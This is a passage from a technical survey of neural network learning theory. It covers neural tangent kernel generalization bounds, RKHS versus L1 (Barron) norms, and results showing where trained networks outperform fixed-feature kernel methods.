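plus a term of order √(log(n/(λ₀δ))/n), with probability at least 1 − δ. Here yᵀK⁻¹y is the inner product of the label vector y with K⁻¹y. Arora and colleagues do not scale their units by √2, so their matrix H is half of K, and their bound reads √(2yᵀH⁻¹y/n).

The quantity yᵀK⁻¹y is the squared RKHS norm of the minimum-norm function that fits every label. By the representer theorem, this function has the form Σᵢ αᵢK(xᵢ, x) with Kα = y, so its squared norm is αᵀKα = yᵀK⁻¹y. Gradient descent finds this function because every step is a linear combination of the gradients at the training inputs, so the weights never move in a direction orthogonal to all of them. The hidden weights therefore travel a total distance of about √(yᵀK⁻¹y), regardless of width. Arora and colleagues then bound the Rademacher complexity of the class of networks whose weights lie within that distance of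 their initial values.

The main term is exactly the general bound for kernel predictors, 2GBR/√n, with G = R = 1 and B² = yᵀK⁻¹y. The theorem extends this bound to networks trained by gradient descent, and one can compute the norm B from the data without training the network.

Two examples show how the labels affect the norm. If the inputs are 60 degrees apart, the kernel between them is 1/3, and K has eigenvalue 4/3 along (1, 1) and 2/3 along (1, −1). Equal labels give yᵀK⁻¹y = 2/(4/3) = 1.5, and opposite labels give 2/(2/3) = 3. If the inputs are only 10 degrees apart, the kernel between them is 0.93. Equal labels now cost 1.04, but opposite labels cost 28.6, because the function has to change from +1 to −1 over a short distance. The eigenvalues also set the speed of training, so opposite labels take about 28 times as long to fit as equal ones. (With n = 2 the bound is above 1 for either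 pair of labels, so the example illustrates only the norm.)

On a large dataset, random labels produce many such conflicts. If a coin flip sets each label to −1 or +1, the average of yᵀK⁻¹y is the sum of the reciprocals of K's eigenvalues. Every diagonal entry of K is 1, so the n eigenvalues add up to n and their reciprocals add up to at least n. The main term is then about 2 or more, which is vacuous for a loss that cannot exceed 1. If the labels instead come from a function of norm B in the kernel's space, yᵀK⁻¹y is at most B² for every sample size, and the main term falls like 1/√n.

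Arora and colleagues computed the bound's main term for pairs of classes from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR (small photographs). The true labels lay mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, while random labels spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors. This explains the earlier observation that networks fit random labels more slowly than true ones. As the researchers replaced more true labels with random ones, the main term and the test error rose roughly together.

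### Width, depth and the benchmark

These theorems require enormous widths. The convergence result on which Arora and colleagues build needs a width of order n⁶/λ₀⁴, multiplied by factors that depend on the failure probability and the size of the initial weights. For n = 1,000 examples, n⁶ alone is 10¹⁸.

Cao and Gu (2019), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks*, extended the guarantee to networks of any depth in which SGD trains every layer, but the required width grows like n⁷. They compare the trained network with functions that are linear in the initial gradients, with each layer's weights moving by at most R/√m. With L layers, the trained network's expected error rate is at most four times the smallest average training loss among these functions, plus a term of order LR/√n and a small term for the failure probability. In terms of the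 kernel, the bound is of order L·√(yᵀK⁻¹y/n), up to logarithms, where K includes the gradients of all layers. For one hidden layer, Cao and Gu point out that including the output weights can only reduce yᵀK⁻¹y. Including them also doubles K(x, x), so the general bound 2GBR/√n can increase by a factor of at most √2 and may decrease by much more.

Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, almost eliminated the required width's dependence on n for classification with one hidden layer. They assume that some function in the tangent kernel's space has the right sign and a size of at least γ, the margin, on every example. The weighting that defines this function must have length at most 1 at every hidden weight vector, a limit on the largest value like the one in Rahimi and Recht's comparison class. The required width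 then grows as a power of log n and as 1/γ⁸, so halving the margin multiplies the width by 256. With γ = 0.1, a training loss of 0.1 and δ = 0.01, their formula gives 5 × 10¹⁴ units for 1,000 examples and 6.5 × 10¹⁴ for a million.

Random labels still require very wide networks in this analysis, because with probability 0.9 they reduce the margin to at most 1/√(20n), and the required width then grows at least like n⁴. The margin can be much larger when the labels follow a pattern. For d-dimensional inputs labelled by the exclusive-or of two coordinates, Ji and Telgarsky show that the margin is at least 1/(60d), even though there are 2^d possible examples.

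Some dependence on the margin is unavoidable in this type of proof. In the same problem, if d is at least 20 and the width is at most √(d − 2)/4, then with probability at least 1/2 the initial gradient features fail to separate even four chosen examples. Gradient descent might still solve the problem at that width, but it would have to change the network's features, and no proof based on a fixed kernel could show this.

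All these guarantees apply to the network that gradient descent returns, but only while its features stay nearly fixed. Like Daniely's 2017 theorem, they compare this network with functions of bounded norm in a kernel's function space. Zhang and colleagues' improper kernel method is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best network in a class, but it does not train a network. Neither kind of theorem shows that gradient descent finds a network nearly as good as the best one in the class.

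### Which functions have a small norm

For one hidden layer, the power series of the kernel shows which functions are cheap to learn. With only the hidden weights trained,

K = t/2 + (t² + t⁴/6 + 3t⁶/40 + …)/π.

By the same calculation as for the power-series kernels, the function (β·x)ᵖ has a squared norm of at most ‖β‖^(2p)/bₚ, where bₚ is the coefficient of tᵖ. When β has length 1, this limit is 3.1 for the square, 19 for the fourth power and 322 for the twentieth. The main term of the bound falls to 0.1 with about 1,300 examples for the square and 129,000 for the twentieth power.

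Norms satisfy the triangle inequality, so sums of such powers are learnable too. Arora and colleagues show that the norm of cos(β·x) − 1 is at most 3b·sinh b in their scaling, where b is the length of β. Bringing the main term to 0.1 takes about 2,500 examples for b = 1 and 250 million for b = 5. (The paper's own example gives b·sinh b as the order of the squared norm, but its theorem gives the square of that.)

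The series has no odd powers above the first because of the network's architecture. Since max(0, a) − max(0, −a) = a, the difference f(x) − f(−x) is a linear function of x for any network f with one hidden layer of rectified linear units and no biases. Therefore, no training method can make such a network represent (β·x)³ on the whole sphere.

Agarwala, Das and colleagues (2020), in *Learning the gravitational force law and other analytic functions*, add a constant coordinate to the input, which acts as a bias and brings in all powers. Their result covers analytic functions, meaning functions with a convergent power series. Let g̃ be the series of g with every coefficient replaced by its absolute value. To learn g(β·x) with error ε, a number of examples of order

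(b·g̃′(b) + g̃(0))²/ε²

is enough, if b is within the series' radius of convergence. The norm bounds for products and compositions follow the product and chain rules of calculus, so one can work out a bound for a complicated formula from its parts. *One Network Fits All?* (2021) states the same bound for networks of finite width, polynomial in the number of examples, that SGD trains.

Agarwala and colleagues apply these rules to Newton's law of gravitation. For k bodies, they approximate 1/r³ by a polynomial in r² and obtain a sample size of k^O(log(k/ε)), provided the ratio R of the largest to the smallest distance stays fixed. When R is large, their printed estimate of the approximation error grows with the polynomial's degree, but summing the tail of the series directly supports a degree of the order they use. The resulting sample sizes are impractical, exceeding 10²⁰⁰⁰ examples for five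 bodies with ε = 0.1 and R = 10.

In the experiments, rectified linear networks with 1,000 hidden units learned the force well for up to hundreds of bodies from 4.5 million training examples. A network with exponential activations and a frozen hidden layer, used to approximate a Gaussian kernel, did worse as the number of bodies grew, and at 400 bodies its error exceeded half the range of the forces. The bounds predict this ranking because the Gaussian kernel's coefficients shrink much faster, which gives high powers larger norms. But the rectified linear networks had finite width, so their features could move during training, and the result supports the kernel explanation only indirectly.

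Adding the constant coordinate made little difference in these experiments, and Agarwala and colleagues suggest that the trouble with odd powers may come from the proof. The restriction on odd powers is real when the inputs include both x and −x, but it may not matter for this dataset, where all positions and masses were nonnegative.

### Noisy labels and recent rates

Fitting every label exactly is a poor strategy when the labels are noisy. Independent noise of variance s² adds at least s²n to the average of yᵀK⁻¹y, so the main term of Arora and colleagues' bound stays at about 2s or more, however large the sample. Early stopping avoids this because gradient descent first fits the directions with large eigenvalues, where the signal usually lies.

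In September 2026, Nguyen and Mücke extended their data-driven stopping rule from random features to networks with one hidden layer and smooth activations. Gradient descent trains both layers, starting from paired units whose outputs cancel. As with random features, the squared error falls at the best possible rate, n^(−2r/(2r + b)), where r is the target's smoothness and b is between 0 and 1. The value of b is smaller when the kernel's eigenvalues shrink faster. For a target just inside the RKHS, with r = 1/2, the rate is 1/√n when b = 1 and approaches 1/n as b approaches 0.

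The result concerns rates, and its constants are far from practical. The procedure tries widths m up to n and accepts one only if m is at least a constant times n·(log n)⁸ divided by the number of directions the fit effectively uses. With r = 1/2 and b = 1, the fit uses about √n directions, so if the constant is 1, no width passes the test until n is around 10²⁹.

Nguyen and Mücke credit Li and colleagues (2025) with optimal rates for deep ReLU networks in the same regime. Nguyen and Mücke's paper on operator-valued kernels, also from 2026, splits a trained network's error into two parts, the network's distance from the linearised model and the linearised model's error, and bounds only the second.

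The stopping rule for networks relies on the same split. It sets the width and the number of steps by running the linearised model, which is faster to evaluate than the network. The theorem then shows that a network trained with those settings achieves the same rate. Running the linearised model already gives the user a kernel predictor with an equally good guarantee.

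## What the same function costs in each feature space

Every guarantee so far uses a norm to calculate how many examples suffice, but the norms belong to different feature spaces, and the standards for the predictor also differ. The table compares the guarantees for a permitted error of ε, omitting constants and logarithms.

| Kernel | Where the features come from | What the predictor should match | Norm that enters | Requirement |
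|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged finite network (Heinemann and colleagues) | Outputs of a threshold network at every setting of its N weights | The average loss in a ball of good networks with radius 1/L | Squared weighting over whole networks, up to L^N | L^N/ε² examples |
| Power series (Zhang and colleagues) | Products of input coordinates | The best network with k hidden layers and weight bound L | F(k, L), from the activation's power series | F(k, L)²/ε² examples |
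| Random features (Rahimi and Recht) | Random units, then frozen | The best function whose weighting of the units stays below C | Largest value of the weighting | C²/ε² examples and as many features |
| Conjugate kernel (Daniely) | Last hidden layer of an infinitely wide random network | The best function of norm B in the kernel's own space | RKHS norm B | B²/ε² steps of SGD at width B⁶/ε⁴ |
| Neural tangent kernel (Arora and colleagues) | Gradients at the initial weights | The labels themselves | yᵀK⁻¹y, the squared norm of the function that fits every label | yᵀK⁻¹y/ε² examples |

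The last column alone therefore does not show which kernel is best. It is more informative to put the same function through several kernels.

### The square and the cube

Take inputs of length 1 and scale every kernel so that K(x, x) = 1. The power-series, conjugate and tangent kernels of fully connected networks then depend only on t = x·x′ and have a series

K = a₀ + a₁t + a₂t² + a₃t³ + …

with no negative coefficients. By the calculation already used for the power-series kernels, (w·x)ʲ has a squared norm of at most 1/aⱼ when w has length 1. It can be slightly smaller, because x·x = 1 on the sphere, which allows one to rewrite a square as a polynomial of degree four and mix the two versions. In high dimensions this saves almost nothing.

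The coefficients take a line or two each:

- The power-series kernel is 1/(2 − t) = 1/2 + t/4 + t²/8 + t³/16 + …
- The conjugate kernel of threshold units is 1 − θ/π, where θ = arccos t = π/2 − arcsin t. It therefore equals 1/2 + arcsin(t)/π = 1/2 + t/π + t³/(6π) + …
- The conjugate kernel of rectified linear units has the threshold kernel as its derivative, since the other terms cancel. Integrating gives 1/π + t/2 + t²/(2π) + t⁴/(24π) + …, and Daniely and colleagues list both series.
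- The tangent kernel of rectified linear units, with only the first layer trained, is t times the threshold kernel, or t/2 + t²/π + t⁴/(6π) + …

The next table gives the resulting limits on the squared norm, first for networks without biases and then for those with them. A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum.

| Kernel | (w·x)², no biases | (w·x)³, no biases | (w·x)², biases | (w·x)³, biases |
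|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power series | 8 | 16 | – | – |
| Threshold, conjugate | infinite | 6π ≈ 19 | 33 | 49 |
| Rectified linear, conjugate | 2π ≈ 6.3 | infinite | 22 | 196 |
| Rectified linear, tangent (first layer) | π ≈ 3.1 | infinite | 6.3 | 38 |

The general bound 2B/√n falls to 0.1 when the number of examples n is 400 times the squared norm B². Reaching that bound for the square function therefore takes about 1,300 examples with the tangent kernel and 3,200 with the power-series kernel. The cube function takes 6,400 with the power-series kernel, and the tangent kernel without biases has no guarantee for it.

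No kernel can have large coefficients at every degree, because the coefficients sum to K(x, x), which is 1. In the tangent kernel, the linear term accounts for half of this total and the squared term for another 32%. The power-series kernel has a positive coefficient at every degree, but the coefficients halve from each degree to the next, so the limit for the twentieth power is 2²¹, about 2.1 million. The corresponding limit is 322 for the tangent kernel and about 6,400 for the conjugate kernel of rectified linear units.

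### Parity and biases

The infinite entries come from symmetry. As the tangent kernel's series showed, symmetry prevents networks of rectified linear units without biases from representing the cube. *Beyond ReLU* (Holzmüller and Schölpple, 2025) extends the argument to other activations by splitting each into an even part, which keeps its value when the input changes sign, and an odd part, which changes sign with the input. A network with one hidden layer and no biases splits in the same way. For threshold units the even part is the constant 1/2, so such a network cannot represent the square.

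If the norm is infinite, no function in the space equals the target on the whole sphere. The predictor can still fit the cube at any finite set of inputs, provided no two are parallel, but the norm of that fit grows without limit as the inputs fill the sphere. For inputs distributed uniformly on a high-dimensional sphere, the best linear fit explains about 60% of the cube's variance, and a kernel of rectified linear units without biases cannot exceed that with any amount of data.

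Biases break the symmetry. Holzmüller and Schölpple require random initial biases for a conjugate kernel. If a bias has the same variance as w·x, it acts like an extra input coordinate fixed at 1, so t becomes (1 + t)/2 in the formulas. Trainable biases are enough for a tangent kernel, even if they start at zero, because the gradient with respect to a bias is a new feature that equals 1 when the unit is on. This feature adds the threshold kernel, which contains the cube.

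Adding biases to the conjugate kernel of rectified linear units also raises the limit for the square from 6.3 to 22, mainly because the constant function then takes 61% of the budget instead of 32%.

A second hidden layer also removes the gaps. The outputs of rectified linear units are never negative, so the inputs to the next layer always share a positive component, which acts as a bias. With two hidden layers and no biases, the conjugate kernel's limits are about 7.2 for the square and 34 for the cube. Holzmüller and Schölpple prove that once the gaps are gone, adding more layers of rectified linear units doesn't change which functions have finite norm, although it can change the norms.

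### Squared weight and total weight

As with random features, a kernel built from neurons represents a function as a weighted average

f(x) = ∫ p(v) φ_v(x) dτ(v),

of neurons φ_v drawn from a fixed distribution τ. The squared RKHS norm is the smallest possible value of ∫ p² dτ, so it is an L2 norm. Chen, Long and Wu (2023), in *The L∞ Learnability of Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, show that every kernel has this form for some choice of features. On the sphere, a kernel that depends only on t even corresponds to neurons with some activation σ(v·x), so this description also fits the power-series kernel.

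*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (Bach, 2014) compares the L2 norm with an L1 norm, the smallest possible value of ∫ |p| dτ. This is the total absolute weight on the neurons. It is never larger than the L2 norm, and it stays finite even if all the weight is on a single neuron. For example, a total weight of 1 spread evenly over a region of probability one in a million has an L1 norm of 1 but an L2 norm of 1,000.

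Penalising a network's squared weights leads to the L1 norm. Suppose training adds half the sum of all squared weights to the loss. The neuron a·max(0, w·x) computes the same function if w is doubled and a is halved, so training can reduce the penalty without changing the function. With a = 8 and ‖w‖ = 2, the penalty is (64 + 4)/2 = 34. Rescaling so that both equal 4 reduces it to 16, which is |a|·‖w‖ and the minimum for this neuron. The minimum penalty for a whole layer is therefore the sum of |a|·‖w‖ over its neurons, which is the L1 norm of the output weights once every incoming weight vector is rescaled to length 1.

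The difference is clearest for a single neuron, which has an L1 norm of at most 1 but, as Bach points out, generally lies outside the L2 space. Holzmüller and Schölpple show that, for inputs with d coordinates, the space of the conjugate kernel of rectified linear units with random biases contains only functions with d/2 + 1 square-integrable derivatives, which is 393 for an image of 784 pixels. A single rectified linear unit is outside this space because it has a kink, so even its second derivative is not square-integrable.

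Bach also finds a gap between the L1 and L2 norms of linear functions, but it disappears when the kernel is rescaled. The L1 norm of w·x is at most 2, because w·x = max(0, w·x) − max(0, −w·x), while the L2 norm grows like √d. However, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given input in high dimensions, so K(x, x) falls like 1/d. The product BR, which determines the number of examples needed, therefore stays constant. When the kernel is rescaled so that K(x, x) = 1, the squared L2 norm of a linear function is 2 in every dimension.

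The L1 norm and the tangent kernel norm differ for functions that vary quickly along one direction. For example, cos(b·w·x) − 1, where w has length 1, can be built from the neurons max(0, w·x − c) and max(0, −w·x − c), with c running from 0 to 1 and a weight of −b²·cos(bc) on each. The total absolute weight is at most 2b², and each incoming weight vector, with its bias, has length at most √2, so the L1 norm is at most 2√2·b². For the tangent kernel, adding up the contributions of the powers in the cosine's series gives an upper bound on the norm of about 200 for b = 5 and 47,000 for b = 10. The corresponding L1 bounds are 71 and 283.

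At b = 5, the kernel needs fewer training examples than the L1 norm. Its bound falls to 0.1 with about 16 million examples (the looser general formula of Arora and colleagues gave 250 million), while Bach's bound for the L1 norm, 8B/√n, needs 32 million. At b = 10, the L1 norm needs fewer, 510 million compared with about 880 billion for the kernel.

Bach proves a more general result for targets that depend on only s unknown directions of the input and change at a limited rate. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the scale of the inputs, the excess risk under the L1 norm falls as n^(−1/(s + 3)), so an error of 0.1 takes about 10,000 examples for s = 1 and 100,000 for s = 2. Without this structure, the input dimension d replaces s in the exponent, and the same error with 100 input coordinates would take 10¹⁰³ examples. Bach's bound for the L2 space has this slower rate even if the target depends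 on a single direction. Later work proved that approximating even one neuron can take exponentially many fixed features, a limitation that Bach's upper bound cannot establish.

### A kernel chosen from the data

The two norms are closely related. In *The Barron Space and the Flow-induced Function Spaces for Neural Network Models*, E, Ma and Wu (2019) study the functions with a finite L1-type norm for rectified linear units, measuring the incoming weights by the sum of their absolute values. They call this set Barron space, after Andrew Barron's work on approximation by networks, and prove that it is the union of the RKHSs for all possible distributions of neurons. The same union appears in *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Two-layer Neural Networks* (2018).

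This is because a distribution can give a neuron more probability instead of a larger coefficient. Suppose a network computes 3 times one neuron minus another, with both incoming weight vectors of size 1, so its total absolute weight is 4. If τ gives the two neurons equal probability, p is 6 for the first and −2 for the second, and the squared RKHS norm is (36 + 4)/2 = 20. If τ instead gives them probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, p is 4 and −4, and the squared norm is 16, which is the square of the total absolute weight and the smallest value any τ can give. In general, drawing neurons in proportion to their absolute weight makes |p| constant, so the L1 norm of a function is the smallest L2 norm it can have under any distribution of neurons.

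A two-layer network with penalised weights acts like a kernel method that also learns its kernel. The network can adapt the distribution of its neurons to the target function, whereas a fixed kernel uses a distribution chosen before any labels are available. If the target is a single neuron, the best kernel has that neuron as its only feature. This describes the network with the smallest penalised loss, which gradient descent may not find. It does not describe training in the kernel regime, where the neurons hardly move.

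Choosing the kernel by searching over every distribution of neurons takes surprisingly little extra data. E and colleagues bound the Rademacher complexity of functions with Barron norm at most Q by 2Q·√(2·ln(2d)/n), for inputs whose d coordinates lie between 0 and 1. If the right kernel were known in advance, the usual bound would be Q/√n. For 784 pixels, the first bound is about 7.7 times the second, so a learner that has to choose the kernel needs about 59 times as many examples to reach the same bound.

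Barron space also closely matches the set of functions that such networks can approximate with bounded total weight. E and colleagues show that m neurons can approximate a function of Barron norm Q with a mean squared error of at most 3Q²/m, so 30,000 neurons are enough for a root-mean-square error of 0.1 when Q = 10. Conversely, any continuous function that is the limit of networks of any width with total weight at most Q has Barron norm at most Q. The result is specific to the activation, and *On Generalized Barron Spaces for Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) determines when the space for one activation and norm contains the space for another.

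### Representer theorems without an inner product

An L1 norm does not come from an inner product. If it did, the squared norms of f + g and f − g would add up to twice the sum of the squared norms of f and g. Let f = max(0, w·x) and g = max(0, −w·x), without biases. Both have L1 norm 1, so the total should be 4. But f + g = |w·x| and f − g = w·x both have norm 2, which gives 8. The proof of the representer theorem for kernels relies on orthogonality and the Pythagorean theorem, so it does not carry over to the L1 norm.

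The appropriate setting is a reproducing kernel Banach space. A Banach space is a complete normed space that need not have an inner product, and "reproducing kernel" means that the value f(x) at any input is at most a constant times the norm of f. *Duality for Neural Networks through Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces* (2022) shows that Barron space has this property. In an RKHS, the property leads to a representer theorem, but *Featured Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces for Learning and Neural Networks* (2026) proves that it does not guarantee one in a Banach space, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for representer-type solutions to exist.

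A representer theorem does hold for the L1 norm. In the plane, the region |a| + |b| ≤ 1 is a square with its corners on the axes, where only one coordinate is nonzero. Similarly, the corners of an L1 ball of functions are single neurons with a plus or minus sign. The training loss depends only on the function's values at the n training inputs, and Bach uses Carathéodory's theorem to show that a mixture of at most n neurons can produce the best values. Training over infinitely many neurons therefore has a solution that is a finite network.

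Recent work extends this beyond one hidden layer and one output. *Neural reproducing kernel Banach spaces and representer theorems for deep networks* (2024) constructs function spaces for deep networks and shows that finite deep networks solve the corresponding infinite-dimensional training problems. *Vector-Valued Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces for Neural Networks and Operators* (2025) covers networks with several outputs, hypernetworks (networks that output the weights of other networks) and DeepONets, which learn maps from functions to functions. *Novel Kernel Models and Exact Representor Theory for Neural Networks* (2024) also treats networks of a fixed finite size as a Banach space, but notes that the space is non-reflexive (taking its dual twice gives a larger space). This appears to rule out the simplest route to a representer theorem.

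These theorems describe the form of a solution, but they are much less helpful for finding it than the kernel version. With a kernel, the inputs determine the n functions K(xᵢ, x), so only their coefficients remain to be found. With the L1 norm there are still at most n functions, but the neurons that define them must be found too.

### Why a small norm is not an algorithm

Minimising a convex loss over an L1 ball is a convex problem, which the conditional gradient method solves in principle. Each step requires finding the neuron whose outputs on the training inputs best align with the direction that reduces the loss, then mixing that neuron into the current predictor. For a smooth loss, the excess loss falls like 1/t after t steps, so the number of steps is manageable, but finding the neuron at each step is difficult.

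For threshold units, finding the best neuron means finding the halfspace with the fewest classification errors. Bach cites a proof by Guruswami and Raghavendra that it is NP-hard to distinguish datasets that some halfspace classifies almost perfectly from datasets on which every halfspace does barely better than guessing. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can therefore approximate the best neuron to within a constant factor. The same holds for rectified linear units. For the quadratic activation, finding the best neuron is an eigenvector problem, which standard software solves quickly.

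Drawing many neurons at random and putting an L1 penalty on their output weights avoids the search. Bach notes that this converges to the right answer as the number of neurons grows, but in general it takes exponentially many draws, since hardly any random neuron is close to the ones needed to represent the target. With an L2 penalty, the same procedure converges quickly to the kernel predictor.

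Solving every step is sufficient for efficient learning but not necessary, so Bach also tried replacing the search with an easier convex problem over a larger set. His relaxations ran in polynomial time, but their guarantees needed a number of examples exponential in d, and he left open whether better relaxations exist. The later lattice-based proof by Zhang and colleagues suggests that they don't, because the L1 norm of the networks in the proof grows only polynomially with d. If the lattice assumption holds, no algorithm can match the best function in an L1 ball on every distribution in time polynomial in the norm, d and 1/ε, even though a polynomial number of examples would be enough.

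## Proofs that fixed features cannot match trained networks

To prove that networks do better than kernels, researchers need targets that gradient training learns but that fixed features cannot represent or approximate with similar resources. Neither the lattice-based hardness proofs nor a large RKHS norm is enough to show this. Researchers have constructed several such targets since 2019. Most of these constructions rely on a convenient distribution of inputs, but two results from the autumn of 2026 do not.

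### Counting the features a class needs

*Limitations of Learning via Embeddings in Euclidean Half Spaces* (Ben-David, Eiron and Simon, 2002) studies dimension complexity. For a class of functions with values −1 and +1, this is the smallest number of features such that every function in the class equals the sign of a weighted sum of those features at every input. The features can be chosen to suit the class, but must be the same for every function in it.

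Parities are the standard example of a class that needs very many features. Let the inputs be d bits, each −1 or +1. A parity is the product of a subset of these bits, such as x₁x₂, so there are 2^d parities. If all inputs are equally likely, any two different parities have zero correlation, because their product is a nonconstant parity, which is +1 as often as it is −1.

The parities are therefore perpendicular vectors of length 1 in the space of functions on the 2^d inputs. Any p features span at most p dimensions, so the squared lengths of all the parities' projections onto that span add up to at most p. Averaged over all the parities, the best weighted sum of the features explains at most a fraction p/2^d of a parity's squared length. With 30 bits and a million features, this is less than 0.1%.

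Using infinitely many features does not remove this limit. By the representer theorem, a kernel predictor is a linear combination of n functions that depend only on the n training inputs, so the same counting argument applies with n in place of p. Learning a typical parity with any fixed kernel therefore takes on the order of 2^d examples.

Parities are problematic as evidence for networks because gradient descent also fails to learn them, for almost the same reason. With the squared loss, the gradient depends on the target only through the average product of the label and the derivative of the network's output with respect to each weight. For any one derivative, the squares of these averages, summed over all 2^d parities, equal the derivative's mean square. A typical parity therefore affects the gradient by only 2^(−d/2) times the derivative's size. For 30 bits that is 1 part in 32,768,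 and distinguishing an effect that small from sampling noise takes about a billion examples.

Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, notes that Gaussian elimination learns parities efficiently, although their dimension complexity is exponential in d. Specially designed networks can simulate Gaussian elimination, but researchers strongly believe that ordinary networks with standard gradient training cannot learn parities efficiently.

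Karchmer and Malach (2025), in *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, point out that gradient descent learns parities much more easily when the bits are biased. Suppose each of 100 bits is +1 with probability 3/4, so that its mean is 1/2, and the target is the product of three of them. Each of these three bits then has a covariance of 1/4 − 1/16 ≈ 0.19 with the label, while the other 97 have none. A few thousand examples are enough to identify the three bits, and a network can adapt its hidden units to them.

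Fixed features cannot adapt in this way. Once 1/2 is subtracted from every bit to centre it, the target contains a product of three centred bits, which has a mean square of 0.75³ ≈ 0.42. The 161,700 such products, one for each choice of three bits, are uncorrelated. By the counting argument, any 10,000 fixed features therefore leave a mean squared error of at least 0.39 on average over these targets, whereas predicting zero gives an error of 1.

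### A single neuron with Gaussian inputs

Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, prove that random features are inefficient at approximating even one rectified linear unit. They begin with a linear target w·x, where w has length 1, and use random linear functions as features. If there are at most half as many features as input dimensions, with overwhelming probability every weighted sum of them has a mean squared error of at least 1/4. This is because the random directions span only part of the space, and w is unlikely to lie close to that part.

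For the nonlinear case, the inputs are standard Gaussian vectors in d dimensions and the target is max(0, w·x + b). The features can be almost anything, including deep random networks and kernel functions at training points, as long as their distribution does not depend on the target and their size is not exponential in d. Yehudai and Shamir show that some w of length d³ and some b of size at most 6d⁴ + 1 defeat them. If r features with output weights u₁, …, uᵣ achieve a mean squared error of 1/50, then with high probability

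r · max|uᵢ| ≥ exp(cd)/(200d⁴)

for a universal constant c > 0. Either the number of features or the size of the weights must be exponential in d. If the features first apply a random linear map to the input, as an ordinary random network does, the result holds for every w of that length.

The proof uses triangle waves in place of parities. A triangle wave in the direction of w is a sum of about 6d² rectified linear units, and waves in random directions are almost uncorrelated with any fixed function. A moderate number of features with moderate weights therefore cannot approximate a typical wave. If they could approximate every unit in the wave, they could also approximate the wave, so they must fail on at least one of its units.

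The required accuracy is very high. For d = 100, the weight vector has length one million, so w·x typically varies by about a million, while the permitted root-mean-square error is 0.14, or one part in seven million. The theorem therefore does not contradict the kernel algorithm of Goel, Kanade and colleagues, which learns a unit with a weight vector of length 1 in time polynomial in d when the permitted error is fixed.

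Gradient methods can learn a single rectified linear unit from Gaussian inputs. Yehudai and Shamir acknowledge that existing proofs usually omit the bias b, which their hard target needs, but they do not expect this to be a real obstacle. They also conjecture that the number of features must be exponential however large the weights are.

### How many examples a regularised network saves

*Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives a lower bound on the number of examples needed, rather than the number of features, so the bound holds even for infinitely wide networks. In its distribution, only the first two of d coordinates carry information. These are (1, 0) or (−1, 0) when the label is +1, and (0, 1) or (0, −1) when it is −1. Each of the other coordinates is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Four rectified linear units are enough to fit the labels, because the label is always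 |x₁| − |x₂|.

With up to order d² examples, every predictor built from the NTK at the training inputs has an error rate above some positive constant, with high probability. The network that minimises the logistic loss plus a small penalty on its squared weights has an error rate of order √(d/n) after n examples, so order d examples are enough. For d = 1,000 and ignoring constants, the network needs a thousand examples and the kernel a million.

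The L1 and L2 norms predict both rates. Dividing the inputs by √(d − 1) gives them length 1. The label |x₁| − |x₂| is then √(d − 1) times a sum of four neurons, so its squared L1 norm is of order d. For the tangent kernel, the natural way to write the label is x₁² − x₂². This is d − 1 times a difference of two squares, each with a squared norm of at most about 3, so its squared norm is of order d². The lower bound shows that the norm-based guarantee has the right rate here.

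The result applies to the NTK, not to every fixed kernel. Consider the kernel whose features are the squared coordinates, K(x, x′) = x₁²x₁′² + … + x_d²x_d′². The label x₁² − x₂² has a squared norm of 2 under this kernel, and K(x, x) is d − 1, so order d examples are enough. The NTK does badly because it treats all directions alike, whereas this kernel's features were chosen to lie along the coordinate axes.

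Wei and colleagues' guarantee for the network also applies to the minimum of the penalised loss, which training might not find. They prove that noisy gradient descent reaches the minimum in polynomially many steps, but only for infinitely wide networks and under a smoothness condition that rectified linear units do not meet.

### Learning a composite function one layer at a time

Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, prove their guarantee for SGD itself. Their targets have the form

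F(x) + α·G(F(x)),

where F and G are networks with one hidden layer and smooth activations, and α is less than 1. F is the main signal. The second term is fainter and may be very complicated as a function of x, but it is simple as a function of F.

The learner is a three-layer residual network, in which a shortcut carries the first hidden layer's output past the second hidden layer. The first layer learns an approximation of F, and the second learns G from that approximation. The proof requires SGD to train the two layers together, because a first layer trained alone and then frozen might keep an error of order α that the second layer could not correct.

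A kernel has to learn G(F(x)) directly from x. Suppose F consists of two linear functions of d Gaussian inputs and G is a polynomial of degree ten. Earlier guarantees needed order d¹⁰ examples to bring the error below order α, but for fixed α, the residual network reaches an error of order α² with order d examples.

More generally, SGD reaches a mean squared error of δ with about C²/δ² examples for any input distribution, where C measures the size and smoothness of F. For some simple distributions, no kernel method can get its error below √δ with order 1/δ² examples. If α is 0.1 and G has a complexity of about 1, fitting only F leaves a mean squared error of about 0.01, which the network can reduce to about 0.0001.

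The guaranteed error bound is no lower than about α⁴ because the first layer represents F imperfectly. Allen-Zhu and Li refer to follow-up work in which further joint training corrects the first layer and removes this limit.

### Approximate features and weak predictors

Dimension complexity is strict because it requires the right sign at every input for every function in the class. A learner that may get 5% of inputs wrong could manage with far fewer features. *Approximate is Good Enough* (Kamath, Montasser and Srebro, 2020) therefore defines a probabilistic version. This is the smallest number of features for which a single distribution over feature maps gives the best linear predictor an expected loss of at most ε on every target in the class. One variant fixes the input distribution in advance, and the other requires the same random features to work for all input distributions. Karchmer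 and Malach credit Kamath and colleagues with showing that dimension complexity can be exponentially larger than the probabilistic version.

An even weaker requirement is to beat random guessing by any margin. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (Malach, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, gradient descent can reach a small error only if a related tangent kernel beats random guessing. However, the kernel's advantage over guessing may be tiny even when the network becomes very accurate.

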